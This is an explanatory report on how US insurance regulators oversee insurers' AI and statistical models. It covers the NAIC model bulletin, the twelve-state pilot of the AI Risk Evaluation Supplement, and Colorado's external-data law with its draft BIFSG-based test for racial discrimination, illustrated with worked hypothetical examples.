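| Approval and audit | The risk committee approved the restart in July. Internal audit checked the file in September |

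The accuracy test passed throughout because it covers only drivers the insurer accepted. The check on refusals found the problem. The entries on people and on the incident also match what regulators have begun to ask. PYMNTS's *Insurance Regulators Get Schooled on AI Governance* reports that regulators want to know who can approve a model, challenge its output and intervene when it deteriorates, and what the insurer recorded after a vendor made changes.

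### What the bulletin leaves open

The insurer chooses much of what makes this file useful. The bulletin covers what an insurer should monitor reasonably well, but it has much less on who sees a bad result and almost nothing on what must happen next.

The bulletin does not set a test frequency. The insurer in the example checks refusals every quarter, but another could check them every three years and still call this retesting "as necessary". Examiners may ask which thresholds an insurer uses, but the insurer chooses them. With 1,000 expected claims and limits of 0.50 to 1.50, the accuracy test would almost never fail.

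Insurers also have no duty under the bulletin to report failures to the commissioner. Wisconsin suggests considering protocols for escalation and reporting as part of their internal governance. The hypothetical insurer could therefore report the vendor's error only to its risk committee, and the state might learn of it years later in an examination, or from a complaint.

The bulletin's largest gap is that it may not require insurers to remedy harm a model has already done. An insurer's procedures should include methods to "detect and address errors", which could mean only fixing the model. If the insurer had corrected the data on June 12 but let the 1,650 refusals stand, its file would still contain every kind of document on the examiner's list. The 141 drivers would have to rely on some other law, such as the unfair trade practices statute, and would probably never learn that they had a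 reason to use it.

### Principles or fixed tests

Some of these gaps were needed to reach agreement. Consumer groups wanted regulators to address proxy discrimination, in which a neutral factor such as a credit score stands in for a protected characteristic such as race. Hilton (2025), in *Switching Sides*, reports Birrane's view that states would not have adopted a bulletin that addressed it, because regulators fundamentally disagree about the concept. Birrane described the bulletin as "not the last word".

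Days before the final vote, Lindsey Klarkowski of the National Association of Mutual Insurance Companies argued that the word "bias" created a standard "not tethered to the bulletin's governing laws", as Hilton reported. Iowa's commissioner, Doug Ommen, was inclined to delete the word because regulators had no agreed meaning for it. The committee sent the text on anyway, with Iowa abstaining, and Wisconsin's version still refers to "bias analysis and minimization".

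Regulators also had a practical argument for relying on governance. In the July 2023 draft, they noted that reliable demographic data on consumers was scarce, which made it hard to test directly whether a model's decisions were lawful. They cut that sentence from NAIC's October redraft, but the data remained scarce. Fixed thresholds are also a problem, because those that suit a large portfolio give frequent false alarms in a small group. By 2025, Ommen was also arguing that tougher rules would be "premature" until governance records and a new examination questionnaire had shown regulators what insurers actually do.

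Birny Birnbaum, a consumer advocate, told Hilton that the bulletin was "devoid of any actual guidance" and that its key message was "obey the law". In his view, regulators had spent years telling insurers what they already knew they had to do, without explaining how. His group, the Center for Economic Justice, had offered an alternative, *Proposed Guidance / Model Bulletin* (2023), which would treat every AI system that affects consumers as high-risk. Insurers would have to trace a customer's result to specific data, so that the customer could correct an error and get a new decision. They would also have to test for discrimination by one common method and send the results to the state.

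That method adds a protected characteristic to the model as a control variable. Suppose a pricing model multiplies premiums by 1.40 for drivers with poor credit. An analyst refits it with race included, and the multiplier falls to 1.10. This means most of the apparent effect of credit came from its correlation with race. If the multiplier falls only to 1.38, credit predicts claims largely independently of race. An insurer that thought the method misleading could submit a second analysis, but it would still have to report the first so that the state could compare companies.

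The regulators have a strong case against a single numerical limit for all insurers, and the lack of demographic data is a real obstacle to the discrimination test. But a commissioner could require insurers to set their own thresholds in advance, test on a stated schedule and report when a model fails. None of these requirements needs data on race or an agreed definition of bias, so the advocates seem to be right on these points.

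Cole, Fier and Marzen (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Insurance Regulation*, take a position in between. They propose that future bulletins include non-binding guidance on how often to test (quarterly, twice a year or yearly) and on baseline tests for fairness, accuracy and drift, along with more detailed non-binding guidance on recording error rates. They also suggest adding an AI supplement to the annual statements that insurers file, so that regulators would no longer depend on occasional surveys.

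### What insurers report about their own testing

The NAIC ran four such surveys between 2021 and 2025. The table uses the figures that Cole and colleagues compiled, except for the overall share in health insurance, which comes from Humphreys. All the percentages include companies that plan to use AI or are exploring it.

| Line | Year | Companies answering | Any use of AI | Claims | Fraud detection |
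| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Car | 2021 | 193 | 88% | 80% | 58% |
| Home | 2023 | 194 | 70% | 60% | 55% |
| Life | 2023 | 161 | 58% | not given | not given |
| Health | 2025 | 93 | 92% | 54% | 65% |

The car insurance figures are five years old and surely too low now. *Health Insurance Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning Survey Results* (DeFrain, Andrews and colleagues) reports that 84% of health insurers were already using AI.

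Only the health survey asked about testing in any detail, so there are no comparable figures for the other lines of insurance. The percentages below are shares of the companies that answered each question.

| Health insurers, 2025 | Yes | No | Share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Test for drift | 63 | 25 | 72% |
| Test outcomes for bias | 63 | 21 | 75% |
| Test modelling data for bias | 59 | 25 | 70% |
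| Audit their models | 59 | 25 | 70% |
| Document accuracy | 69 | 15 | 82% |
| Document drift | 60 | 24 | 71% |
| Document unfair discrimination | 53 | 31 | 63% |

Nearly 92% of these insurers told Humphreys and the other states' experts that they had governance principles modelled on the NAIC's, but more than a quarter did not test for drift. Unfair discrimination, which the law forbids, was the subject they were least likely to document. This supports Birnbaum's complaint, because a company can adopt principles without testing its models.

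Actual practice is probably worse than the survey suggests. The survey was aimed at large companies, most with more than $250 million in annual premiums, and small insurers have fewer analysts. A company that tested once in 2022 could also truthfully answer yes. But DeFrain and colleagues note that the 16 states that ran the survey agreed not to use the answers to judge compliance, so insurers had less reason than usual to exaggerate.

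### Adoption and enforcement

By May 1, 2026, 24 states and the District of Columbia had adopted the bulletin, according to NAIC (2026). Alaska was first, in February 2024, and 15 of the 25 had adopted it by the end of July 2024. Adoption then slowed, and Hawaii, in December 2025, was the only state to adopt it after Wisconsin. California, Colorado, New York and Texas have their own rules or guidance. The other 22 states, including Florida and Georgia, appear on neither list, but insurers there must still obey general state insurance laws.

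Regulators have to rely on the older statutes for enforcement. A weak AIS Program is not an offence in itself, so if a Wisconsin insurer's fraud model delayed claims unfairly, the commissioner would have to show a breach of the claims settlement rule or the unfair trade practices statute. The resulting order might not mention the bulletin, which makes it hard to count enforcement actions based on the bulletin.

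Compliance with the bulletin is also hard to measure. After its adoption, NAIC actuary Dorothy Andrews opened a discussion on how regulators "might operationalize the bulletin" and which parts of an insurer's work they could measure against it, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *NAIC regulators debate the scope of AI guardrails*. Twelve states are now piloting the examination questionnaire, which is one attempt to measure compliance.

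Connecticut adopted the bulletin in February 2024 and is now proposing further requirements. Rodriguez (2026), in *Connecticut proposes ongoing testing of AI in underwriting and claims*, reported on December 4 that insurers there would also need a way to halt unauthorized actions by AI.

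## The twelve-state pilot: how US regulators examine deployed models

Connecticut is also one of twelve states that have spent much of 2026 testing the NAIC's AI Risk Evaluation Supplement, a questionnaire meant to standardize the information examiners request about insurers' AI. The others are California, Colorado, Florida, Iowa, Louisiana, Maryland, Pennsylvania, Rhode Island, Vermont, Virginia and Wisconsin. The questionnaire doesn't depend on the model bulletin, which at least three of the twelve (California, Colorado and Florida) have not adopted.

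Regulators used to call it the AI Systems Evaluation Tool. PYMNTS reports that they changed the name to reduce confusion about its purpose, and that the tool is not a certification programme, a rating system or a new law.

### Who got the questions

In December 2025, Iowa's commissioner, Doug Ommen, expected ten insurers to take part, as Hilton reported in *NAIC's 2026 AI evaluation pilot moves ahead as industry balks*. The states then mostly approached domestic insurers, those with their legal home in the state, according to Bressler's *Technological Advancements Are Top of Mind at the NAIC* (2026), a law firm's client alert. This was convenient because a department already supervises its domestic insurers' finances. But regulators did not choose the companies at random, so the pilot can't show how common any practice is across the industry.

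The twelve states began work in March and met nearly every week to compare notes. In minutes that NAIC (2026) released in August, Wisconsin's commissioner, Nathan Houdek, reported that some states had added the supplement to an examination they had already planned, either a market conduct examination or a financial examination, which checks an insurer's accounts and solvency. Others sent it as a separate questionnaire. Examination schedules probably explain much of the difference, because a state whose pilot company had no examination due in 2026 would have had to open one just for the pilot. States could also change the questions or add their own.

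An examiner can check a company's answers against its claim files, but a regulator who sends only the questionnaire has to rely on the company's own account until someone investigates further. Michael Humphreys, Pennsylvania's commissioner, told InsuranceNewsNet that his state first asks about the use and scope of a company's AI and may go deeper depending on the answers.

The pilot companies probably faced more questions than most insurers will. According to minutes from NAIC (2026), Houdek said at a February meeting that regulators would keep the pilot's scope broad to collect as much information as possible, then narrow it using what they learned.

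### Version 5.0, exhibit by exhibit

The NAIC's working group on AI introduced version 5.0 at the end of August 2026. It has four exhibits, all optional for the state.

In Exhibit A, the insurer counts its AI systems in 13 areas of work, from marketing to reinsurance. It then counts the models with a "direct consumer impact" and those with a "material financial impact", dividing each group into GLMs, generative or agentic models, and everything else. Here is part of the exhibit as a fictional car insurer might complete it, without the financial columns.

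| Area | AI systems in use | GLMs with direct consumer impact | Generative or agentic | Other |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pricing | 3 | 12 | 0 | 1 |
| Claims | 4 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Fraud | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The company has 12 pricing GLMs because it fits two for each of six types of cover, one for the number of claims and one for their average cost. In the fraud row, it lists a system but no models with direct consumer impact. Under version 5.0, only models that automate or augment decisions count as having that impact, and this insurer classes its fraud score as "support". Customers with handwritten invoices would still be affected if the score delayed their payments.

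Regulators can get round this with a new request in the second part of Exhibit A, which explicitly asks insurers for a model inventory. Earlier drafts only implied that regulators wanted one. The inventory should give each model's name, use, effect on consumers and finances, and inherent risk, which is the risk before any controls. An examiner can then see which models the insurer has rated low-risk and disagree. Because inherent risk excludes controls, an insurer also can't rate a claims model as low-risk on the grounds that an employee reviews every denial.

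Exhibit B covers the AIS Program and comes in two alternative formats, a narrative and a checklist. In the narrative, the insurer describes who maintains the programme, what the board sees and how staff judge whether individual models work. For systems that affect consumers directly, the insurer should also explain how staff find and resolve errors and whether it cut jobs when it introduced the system. The checklist has 16 topics, and the insurer gives a document name and page number for each. The topics include whether a system should continue in use as designed and how the company tracks complaints caused by AI.

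Both formats carry a disclaimer, in wording suggested by Coral Manning of the Wisconsin department, that the questions create no new requirements for an AIS Program. An insurer that answers that it has no process for tracking such complaints would therefore not be admitting to a violation, though the examiner might well ask why it has none.

Exhibit C, which covers high-risk models in use, contains most of the questions about how models perform after launch. It has 15 entries per model. Several are basic facts, such as the version number, the date the insurer started using the model, who built it and whether the insurer can modify it. In entry 11, the insurer must discuss how it tests the model's outputs, for example for drift, accuracy, unfair discrimination, unfair trade practices and declining performance. The same entry covers validation before launch and continuing monitoring. Entry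 12 is the date of the last test.

Those two entries matter most, but they require little detail. An insurer can answer entry 11 by describing its procedures without giving any test results. It could truthfully write "We monitor accuracy and drift quarterly and escalate exceptions to the model risk committee" even if its last four reports were all bad. Entry 12 has room for only one date, so an examiner can't tell from it whether the insurer tests every quarter or has tested once. Exhibit B covers the frequency, scope and method of testing, but not the results. The model bulletin is more demanding because its list of documents includes the measurements and thresholds an insurer uses for a model.

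The date of the last test is still useful when read with the other facts. If version 4 of a claims model went live on June 1 and the last test was in February, nobody has tested version 4 on real claims.

Entry 15 covers any regulatory action over the model, from informal agreements to fines and restitution. A truthful answer can reveal a failing model only if another authority has already identified the failure.

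### The insurer decides what is high-risk

An insurer completes Exhibit C only for models that the state requests, and it uses its own criteria to decide which models are "high-risk". It should consider materiality when applying those criteria. The regulator may set the materiality threshold or let the insurer use an internal one, which the insurer must then disclose and justify.

Materiality comes from financial examinations, where it means the dollar amount above which an error would change the examiner's view of the insurer's finances. This threshold is sensible for judging solvency but poorly suited to detecting harm to customers. If a pricing model overcharged 3,000 drivers by $150 a year, the total would be $450,000. A company with a $10 million threshold could treat that as immaterial, even though it would matter a good deal to the drivers.

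Version 5.0 partly deals with this by counting consumer impact separately from financial impact. But the company still states a single threshold at the top of Exhibit A, which the NAIC staff's summary of changes describes as the one the company used to decide what its responses cover. A regulator concerned about consumers would do better to set the threshold itself, or to state that it doesn't apply to the consumer columns.

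Exhibit D lists 25 kinds of data, including aerial imagery, driving behaviour, job history, social media and voice analysis. The insurer explains how its models use each kind and whether the data come from inside the company or from a named vendor. The exhibit has no entry for the age or accuracy of the data. The vendor names could matter more than the rest of the exhibit, because if one state finds that a roof-condition score has gone wrong, other states could look up which of their insurers buy it.

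One row covers age, gender and ethnicity or race together. Regulators could use it to identify an insurer that reports using race as a model input, but a model can produce racial disparities without that input.

### Whether GLMs belong in scope

The American Council of Life Insurers (ACLI) has tried to get ordinary statistical models out of the supplement since before the pilot. In December 2025, according to minutes from NAIC (2026), the ACLI's Karin Gyger proposed excluding algorithms that do not make autonomous decisions. By July 2026 the council had shifted its argument from autonomy to transparency. In a letter to Houdek, it asked regulators to exclude models with "transparent and explainable structures", at minimum GLMs and generalized additive models (GAMs), which resemble GLMs but let a factor's effect follow a curve. It argued that such models are well understood and already covered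 by existing procedures, and that including them would add a great deal of reporting for little regulatory value.

Including generalized linear models (GLMs) creates a real burden. In the invented car insurer's table, GLMs are 13 of the 19 models with direct consumer impact, and excluding them would cut the pricing row from 13 models to one.

But that would also remove nearly everything that sets the company's prices. A readable formula makes it easier to see why a customer pays a given price, but nobody can tell from the formula, or from a rate filing, that the world has changed since actuaries fitted it. The coefficients of car insurers' GLMs were as readable in April 2020 as in February, but the prices they produced had become badly wrong.

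The ACLI also cited an analysis by EIOPA, the European supervisory authority. According to the ACLI's summary, the analysis found that the risks of GLMs and GAMs come mainly from governance and business practices, and less from the model's architecture. This seems to support the regulators' case more than the ACLI's, since the supplement is about governance and business practices.

Regulators heard from a panel of actuarial organizations on July 22 about whether to include generalized linear models (GLMs), and then kept them in. New guidance in version 5.0 classes GLMs as one machine learning technique among many, "not without risk of causing unfair discrimination", and lists ongoing performance monitoring among the controls they need. As a concession, Exhibit A now gives GLMs a separate column, so a regulator can see when a company uses nothing else and stop there. Law360's *NAIC Expands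 Insurer AI Evaluation Pilot To Machine Learning* reported in September that the pilot's scope was broadening. If that refers to the new guidance, "expands" is a bit strong, since the ACLI was already complaining in July that the definition of an AI system could cover fixed pricing formulas.

This is a reasonable compromise on paperwork, but a regulator in a hurry may treat "only GLMs" as "low risk". In car and home insurance, that would exempt many of the models used to set premiums.

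### Other objections, and what regulators changed

Companies had reason to be wary of the pilot. Mondaq's legal commentary *What to Do if You Receive a NAIC AI Systems Evaluation Tool* describes a pilot request as effectively an early examination-style inquiry that may influence which companies and topics examiners pick. That looks correct, because under the supplement's instructions the answers should affect the nature, timing and extent of any further procedures.

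On November 5, 2025, regulators circulated a revised draft with a summary of an earlier round of comments and their responses to it, according to NOLHGA (2025), the national organization of life and health guaranty associations. The ACLI's July 2026 letter concerned version 4.0, which the pilot states used. The table compares the letter's main requests, and one that Gyger made in December, with the text of version 5.0.

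| ACLI request | Version 5.0 |
| --- | --- |
| Let a company give several states the same submission | Regulators "may accept" an earlier submission to any state if it is still current |
| State the confidentiality protections | Answers are confidential under the requesting state's law, and regulators should cite the statutes |
| Mark which parts are for market conduct and which for financial examinations | No division by exhibit, but separate columns for consumer and financial impact |
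| Accept approximate counts of models | Companies provide "the most current counts" |
| Count only systems used in the past 12 months | No definition of "currently in use" |
| Limit "insurance regulatory standards" to six named laws | No definition |
| Drop the rows for legal work and services to agents | Both rows are gone |
| Delete Exhibit D, or limit it to high-risk models | Exhibit D stays, with one column fewer |

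The council had the most influence on definitions and layout. Version 5.0 uses its wording for the "other" row of Exhibit A almost unchanged. On the larger questions, regulators mostly kept their discretion and added language about using it sparingly. For example, they can drop irrelevant questions from a limited examination, but don't have to.

The complaint about duplication seems the strongest of these. A national insurer could receive the supplement from a dozen states within a year, and under the "may accept" wording it can't be sure that one good answer will be enough. Requiring states to accept a recent submission would put little burden on them, provided each could still ask about its own customers. The objection to Exhibit D is weaker because, although completing 25 rows is tedious, regulators ought to know if a company has the problem of being unable to name the vendors that supply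 its models' data.

Confidentiality is harder to judge. Insurers are unlikely to hand over test results that competitors or plaintiffs' lawyers could read, but keeping the results confidential means that customers and researchers won't learn which models failed. According to NAIC (2026), one speaker at the February meeting stressed the importance of regular public reporting on the pilot, covering both the feedback and the states' experience.

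The supplement also falls well short of the common discrimination test that Birny Birnbaum's Center for Economic Justice had proposed. Under version 5.0, each company chooses its own tests and describes them. Two insurers could give almost identical answers to entry 11 even if one's test would catch a 10% disparity and the other's would miss a 50% disparity.

### Adoption, findings and California's survey

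The working group planned to open version 5.0 to comment for 30 days in September and version 6.0 for 14 days in October, then consider adopting version 7.0 at the NAIC's Fall National Meeting. NAIC's *2026 Charges*, the group's official page, lists public discussions of the supplement on October 8 and November 2 and a one-hour session at the national meeting on November 16. It is unclear whether versions 6.0 and 7.0 came out as planned or members adopted the supplement at that session.

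The schedule left little time to learn from the pilot. The states were to survey companies until September 30, less than seven weeks before the planned vote. The NAIC warned that some pilots might not be finished by the end of September.

The lessons regulators published in August are about the form. Companies had trouble with materiality, the difference between an AI system and an AI model, and the scope of individual questions, so the staff rewrote those parts. Neither the August minutes nor the summary of changes shows how many pilot companies test for drift, how many had an out-of-date inventory, or whether any state found a model that was harming customers. Regulators could answer all three questions without breaching confidentiality by publishing counts that don't name companies.

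California is a pilot state but is now also collecting its own information. Insurance Journal's *California Seeks Insurer Input on AI Use, Public Workshop Planned* (2026) reported on November 16 that the state's insurance department had opened a "Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Survey", with responses due on December 30. The survey covers how insurers deploy and govern AI, what vendors do and how AI affects operations. On December 15, the department will hold an online workshop, open to consumers, researchers and companies, on subjects including fairness, human oversight and insurers' responsibility for vendors' technology.

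California's survey is meant to help the state decide whether it needs further safeguards, transparency standards or guidance, while the supplement helps an examiner assess one company under existing law. The survey could give a broader picture than a pilot with a few chosen insurers. But its announced topics do not include the results of monitoring, so the department may learn more about how companies organize their oversight than about how their models perform.

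### A failing model or a missing document

Suppose the state sent the supplement in April 2026 to the invented insurer whose vendor's faulty accident data went unnoticed from March to June.

The insurer would report its application model in Exhibit A and attach a written AIS Program for Exhibit B. In Exhibit C it would describe its quarterly accuracy test and its review of refused applicants, and give a recent test date. In Exhibit D it would name the vendor. Every answer would be complete and honest, but the regulator would not learn that the model had been wrongly refusing drivers the whole time, because the insurer didn't yet know it.

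The supplement would work better with an insurer that doesn't test at all. An examiner who reads in Exhibit C that a company doesn't test a model for drift can act on that answer, which the states behind the 2025 health survey had agreed not to do. This is an improvement, and for a regulator with few data scientists, finding missing tests may be the best first use of their time. But a missing test doesn't show whether the model is failing.

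The examiner needs the files to find the wrong refusals. Suppose 9% of the refusals are mistakes, as in the insurer's own review, and the examiner picks 50 at random for an independent underwriter to decide afresh. The chance that none of the 50 is a mistake is 0.91⁵⁰, or just under 1%. A few days' work on files would therefore almost certainly identify a wrongly refused driver, which the questionnaire failed to do. This supports the approach of the states that used the supplement inside an examination, as long as their examiners went on to review files.

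Complaints can also point examiners to a model, and insurers answer a question about them in Exhibit B. But Miguel Romero of the NAIC's staff said at a meeting in August that regulators had heard people increasingly use AI to write complaints, which can make it harder to identify the underlying problem and check the facts (minutes in NAIC, 2026).

Regulators could learn more from the questionnaire by adding three items to Exhibit C: the results of the last four tests, the limit the insurer set before each one, and what the insurer did the last time a result fell outside the limit. Most insurers that monitor their models already have this information. An insurer could still choose a weak test or a generous limit, but the examiner would see both. Each state may add its own questions, so none has to wait for the NAIC to agree.

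## Colorado: external data rules and testing for racial disparities

Colorado, one of the twelve pilot states, had binding rules on insurers' models before NAIC members approved their bulletin. In 2021 its legislature passed SB21-169, which forbids insurers from using external data in ways that discriminate unfairly and requires the state's insurance commissioner to write rules for testing for such discrimination. Life, car and health insurers must now document and monitor their models, but as of June 2026 the commissioner had not adopted a test for discrimination.

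### What the 2021 law forbids

Colorado Revised Statutes' *Insurers' use of external consumer data and information sources* (2021) contains two bans. The first covers unfair discrimination in any insurance practice on grounds of race or colour, ethnic or national origin, religion, disability, sex, sexual orientation, or gender identity or expression. The second covers using external consumer data and information sources (ECDIS), or any model that relies on them, in a way that unfairly discriminates on those grounds, but it takes effect through rules the commissioner adopts for each type of insurance.

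ECDIS are data that an insurer uses to supplement traditional underwriting or to infer something about a person's lifestyle. The statute's examples include credit scores, social media habits, location, purchases, home ownership, education, occupation and court records. The law applies to marketing, underwriting, pricing and claims.

An insurer can break this law without intending to and without having race in its data. The use of external data is unfair when three conditions hold:

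- The data correlate with a protected trait.
- Their use produces a disproportionately negative outcome for people with that trait.
- That outcome "exceeds the reasonable correlation to the underlying insurance practice", including losses and costs.

Suppose a car insurer charges drivers without a college degree 20% more, and Black drivers in its market are less likely to have a degree. If drivers without degrees cost 20% more in claims, the surcharge matches the losses and the insurer has a good defence. If they cost only 5% more, most of the surcharge has no basis in losses, and education is probably an unlawful proxy for race. The statute doesn't specify how far a surcharge can exceed the difference in losses before it becomes unlawful.

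The American Academy of Actuaries warned that the pending bill could prohibit proven predictors such as miles driven. The third condition largely resolves that concern because miles driven are strongly connected with losses.

The law exempts title insurance, surety bonds and most commercial policies. Insurers don't have to ask customers about their race, and they don't have to test traditional underwriting factors unless a model combines those factors with external data.

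### Regulation 10-1-1

The commissioner's first rule under the law, Regulation 10-1-1, took effect in November 2023 and applied only to life insurers. The commissioner adopted an amended version on August 20, 2025, according to the Casualty Actuarial Society, and it took effect that October. The amended version, the Colorado Division of Insurance's *Governance and Risk Management Framework Requirements*, covers individual life insurance, private car insurance and health benefit plans, but still not home insurance.

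An insurer that sells any of these and uses ECDIS must maintain a governance framework, which resembles the AIS Program in the model bulletin. The main duties are these:

- **Principles and people.** The insurer writes down governing principles. Its board or a board committee oversees the framework, senior managers answer for it, and a group from departments such as legal, actuarial, data science and customer service runs it.
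- **Inventory.** The insurer lists every external data source and every model that uses one, with version control, and explains the reason for each material change.
- **Monitoring.** It documents how it monitors the models' performance, "including accounting for model drift".
- **Complaints.** It gives people the information they need to take meaningful action after an adverse decision. It may use its existing appeals process.
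- **Vendors.** It documents how it chooses vendors and remains responsible for their data and models. A vendor may send documents straight to the Division.
- **Review.** It reviews the whole framework every year.

The inventory duty would help in the hypothetical case of the insurer whose vendor began counting accidents that were the other driver's fault. If the insurer had to record each version of the vendor's data and explain what had changed, its staff would have had a reason to ask about the March update in March. Like the bulletin, though, the regulation sets no frequency, measure or limit for monitoring drift.

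The definition of ECDIS determines which models the regulation covers. For car insurers, it includes credit scores, location and telematics (data from devices that record driving). In comments to the Division, the American Academy of Actuaries described credit-based scores and the place where a car is garaged as traditional factors and warned of overlap with ECDIS. Because the regulation lists these factors anyway, it probably covers nearly every large car insurer. For health plans, the definition excludes a person's medical records, so a model that recommends denying treatment based on those records alone appears to fall outside the framework.

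When a health plan uses external data to inform a denial of prior authorization, a doctor or other provider acting for the insurer must be "ultimately responsible" for the decision. Willkie Farr & Gallagher's *Colorado Division of Insurance Adopts Amended AI Governance Regulation* (2025) describes this as a human-in-the-loop requirement. The regulation doesn't specify what the provider has to read before accepting the model's output.

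The framework also deals only with race, although the statute protects eight other traits. The Division's proposed amendment would have removed that limit, according to Faegre Drinker's *Colorado Division of Insurance Takes Next Steps to Expand AI-Related Governance*, but the adopted text kept it.

### Reports and attestations

| Duty | Life | Car and health |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Progress report | June 1, 2024 | December 1, 2025 |
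| Full framework available to the Division on request | December 1, 2024 | July 1, 2026 |
| First annual compliance report | December 1, 2024 | July 1, 2026 |

The annual report, at most ten pages long, summarises compliance and gives the title and qualifications of the person responsible for each requirement. An officer of the company signs it to attest that the insurer complies. If the insurer can't attest to this, it must submit a corrective action plan. An insurer that uses no external data must have an officer attest to that every year, and it must file a compliance report before it starts using any.

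Insurers that break these rules can face fines, cease-and-desist orders or the loss of their licence. The model bulletin sets no penalties of its own and requires no yearly report. Because one named officer must sign Colorado's report each year, that officer has a personal reason to find out whether the monitoring happened. But ten pages covering every model a large insurer uses leave little room for results, so the Division will still have to request the underlying files.

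### The draft test for life insurers

In September 2023 the Colorado Division of Insurance released a proposed testing rule for life insurance underwriting, *Concerning Quantitative Testing of External Consumer Data and Information Sources*. The proposal contains the most detailed discrimination test the state has published for insurers, which starts by estimating each applicant's race.

The method is Bayesian Improved First Name Surname Geocoding (BIFSG). It begins with the racial mix of people who have the applicant's surname, then adjusts for first name and address:

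probability of race r ∝ (share of people with this surname who are r) × (share of people of race r with this first name) × (share of people of race r who live in this area)

Suppose 60% of people with an applicant's surname are White and 40% are Black, ignoring other groups. The applicant's first name is twice as common among Black people as among White people, and a Black person is three times as likely as a White person to live in the applicant's area. Multiplying the three factors gives 0.6 × 1 × 1 = 0.6 for White and 0.4 × 2 × 3 = 2.4 for Black. Dividing 2.4 by the total of 3.0 gives an 80% probability that the applicant is Black.

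The insurer then runs two annual tests. The first uses logistic regression, which predicts a yes-or-no outcome, to compare approval rates:

log(odds of approval) = b₀ + b₁ Hispanic + b₂ Black + b₃ Asian or Pacific Islander + controls

The insurer compares each group's approval rate with that of White applicants, and may control for policy type, amount of cover, age, gender and tobacco use. If the difference has a p-value below 0.05 and is at least five percentage points, the insurer must then test individual variables.

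Here is how that would work for an invented company with 10,000 applications, leaving out the controls.

| Estimated group | Applicants | Approved | Rate | p-value | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| White | 7,000 | 6,300 | 90% | baseline | baseline |
| Black | 1,000 | 840 | 84% | below 0.001 | Test individual variables |
| Hispanic | 1,500 | 1,320 | 88% | 0.02 | Stop, because the gap is under 5 points |
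| Asian or Pacific Islander | 500 | 455 | 91% | 0.47 | Stop, because the gap could be chance |

The odds of approval are 9 to 1 for White applicants and 5.25 to 1 for Black applicants, so b₂ is about −0.54. The insurer converts this back into a difference of six percentage points in approval rates.

If a company a tenth of this size had the same approval rates, with 84 of 100 Black applicants and 630 of 700 White applicants approved, the p-value would rise to about 0.07 and the company could stop after the first step despite the six-point gap. The American Academy of Actuaries (2023) raised this problem of small samples in its comments on the draft and asked the Division to consider how smaller companies should test.

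The draft partly addresses this problem by pooling each year's applications with those from earlier years. If the small company had the same results for a second year, the pooled p-value would be about 0.01 and the gap would be statistically significant. But pooling makes the test slow to detect a new problem. If approval rates were equal for four years and a vendor's update then opened a 20-point gap in the fifth, the pooled gap would be about four points, and the insurer could again stop without further testing.

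The second annual test compares premiums per $1,000 of cover, using linear regression with the same controls. The insurer again checks first whether a group's results differ significantly, in the statistical sense, from those of White customers, and then whether the group pays at least 5% more than the average for all policies. Switching the baseline from White customers to all policies can hide a gap. Suppose half of an insurer's customers are White and pay $2.00, and half are Hispanic and pay $2.16. The Hispanic customers pay 8% more than the White ones but only 3.8% more than the average of $2.08, so the insurer doesn't have to investigate.

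### Testing single variables

If either gap is large enough, the insurer fits two more regressions on the same outcome, one with all its underwriting variables, both external and traditional, and one that adds estimated race. If the coefficient of any external variable differs between the two, that variable and the model using it are considered unfairly discriminatory under the draft. The insurer must immediately take reasonable steps to correct the outcome and test again.

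Suppose the coefficient for a poor credit score moves from −0.80 to −0.62 when the insurer adds race to the regression, while the coefficient for home ownership moves from 0.300 to 0.298. The first change suggests that credit score was partly standing in for race. The second is trivial, but both variables fail because the draft sets no minimum change. The Academy objected that adding variables to a regression often changes the existing coefficients, because the regression estimates them jointly. This objection seems right, and the Division could address it by setting a minimum.

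A second fault, which is harder to fix, is that these regressions predict the insurer's own decisions, while the legal question is whether those decisions match the risk. Suppose a company charges $2.00 per $1,000 of cover, plus $0.50 for anyone with a poor credit score. A regression of price on credit score recovers both numbers, and adding race changes neither, because the score already explains every difference in price. The score therefore passes the test, even if it is the only reason Black customers pay more and has no connection with mortality.

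In a proposal to the NAIC, the Center for Economic Justice described a similar method, which refits the pricing model with race included. That method avoids this problem if the model predicts claims. Life insurers would find it difficult to fit such a model, since they may wait decades for enough deaths among recent customers. They could compare the external variable with mortality in older or pooled data, but the draft doesn't require this.

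### How errors in BIFSG change the gap

Insurers' lawyers have focused on the estimates of race. Debevoise & Plimpton's *Colorado Approves Extension of AI Regulation to Health and Auto Insurers* (2025) argues that requiring BIFSG "introduces a significant error rate into the analysis". The Academy made the narrower point that results can depend on which census an analyst uses and whether the analyst assigns each person to one racial group or counts them partly towards several. For example, the applicant with an 80% probability of being Black could count as one Black applicant or as 0.8 of one.

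The best-known measurement comes from *Using First Name Information to Improve Race and Ethnicity Classification* (2018) by Ioan Voicu, an economist at the OCC, a US bank regulator. Voicu added first names to an older method that estimates race from surname and address, then compared the estimates with the race that mortgage applicants had reported. First names improved accuracy modestly overall and most for Black applicants, for whom the older method was least accurate. When Voicu used the estimates to measure racial differences in mortgage pricing and approval, they introduced only very small biases into the measurements.

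That is a good reply to the claim that BIFSG is too inaccurate to use, because a method can be wrong about many individuals and still measure a group difference well. But the biases may not be as small for an insurer with different customers, and errors can make a gap look larger or smaller than it is.

Suppose 80% of the people classed as Black are Black and the rest are White, while 5% of those classed as White are Black. If these errors are unrelated to approval, the measured gap is 0.80 − 0.05 = 0.75 times the true gap. A true gap of six points would be measured as 4.5 points, which is below the draft's trigger, and a measured gap of six points would imply a true gap of eight. Such random errors therefore help the insurer.

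Errors can also exaggerate a gap when they depend on something that affects approval. BIFSG identifies a larger share of Black applicants in mostly Black neighbourhoods than elsewhere. Suppose an insurer approves 90% of White applicants, 82% of Black applicants in mostly Black neighbourhoods and 90% of Black applicants elsewhere. If half of its Black applicants live in each type of area, the true gap is four points. If BIFSG identifies only the first half and classes the others as White, the insurer measures a gap of eight points and has to test variables it might not otherwise have had to test.

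An insurer could estimate both effects by asking a sample of customers to report their race voluntarily and comparing their answers with BIFSG's estimates. The law permits this but doesn't require it. Without such a check, a regulator should not be much reassured by a measured gap of 4.5 points, or treat one of 5.5 as proof that a variable is unlawful. The five-point trigger makes more sense as a reason to investigate. The draft uses it that way until the single-variable test, where a changed coefficient counts as a finding of discrimination.

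### What became of the testing rule

The draft would have required first results by April 1, 2024, but the Division never adopted it. The American Council of Life Insurers wrote an alternative draft, and the American Academy of Actuaries (2024) commented on it that July. The Division had not updated its own draft by September 2025, according to Debevoise & Plimpton.

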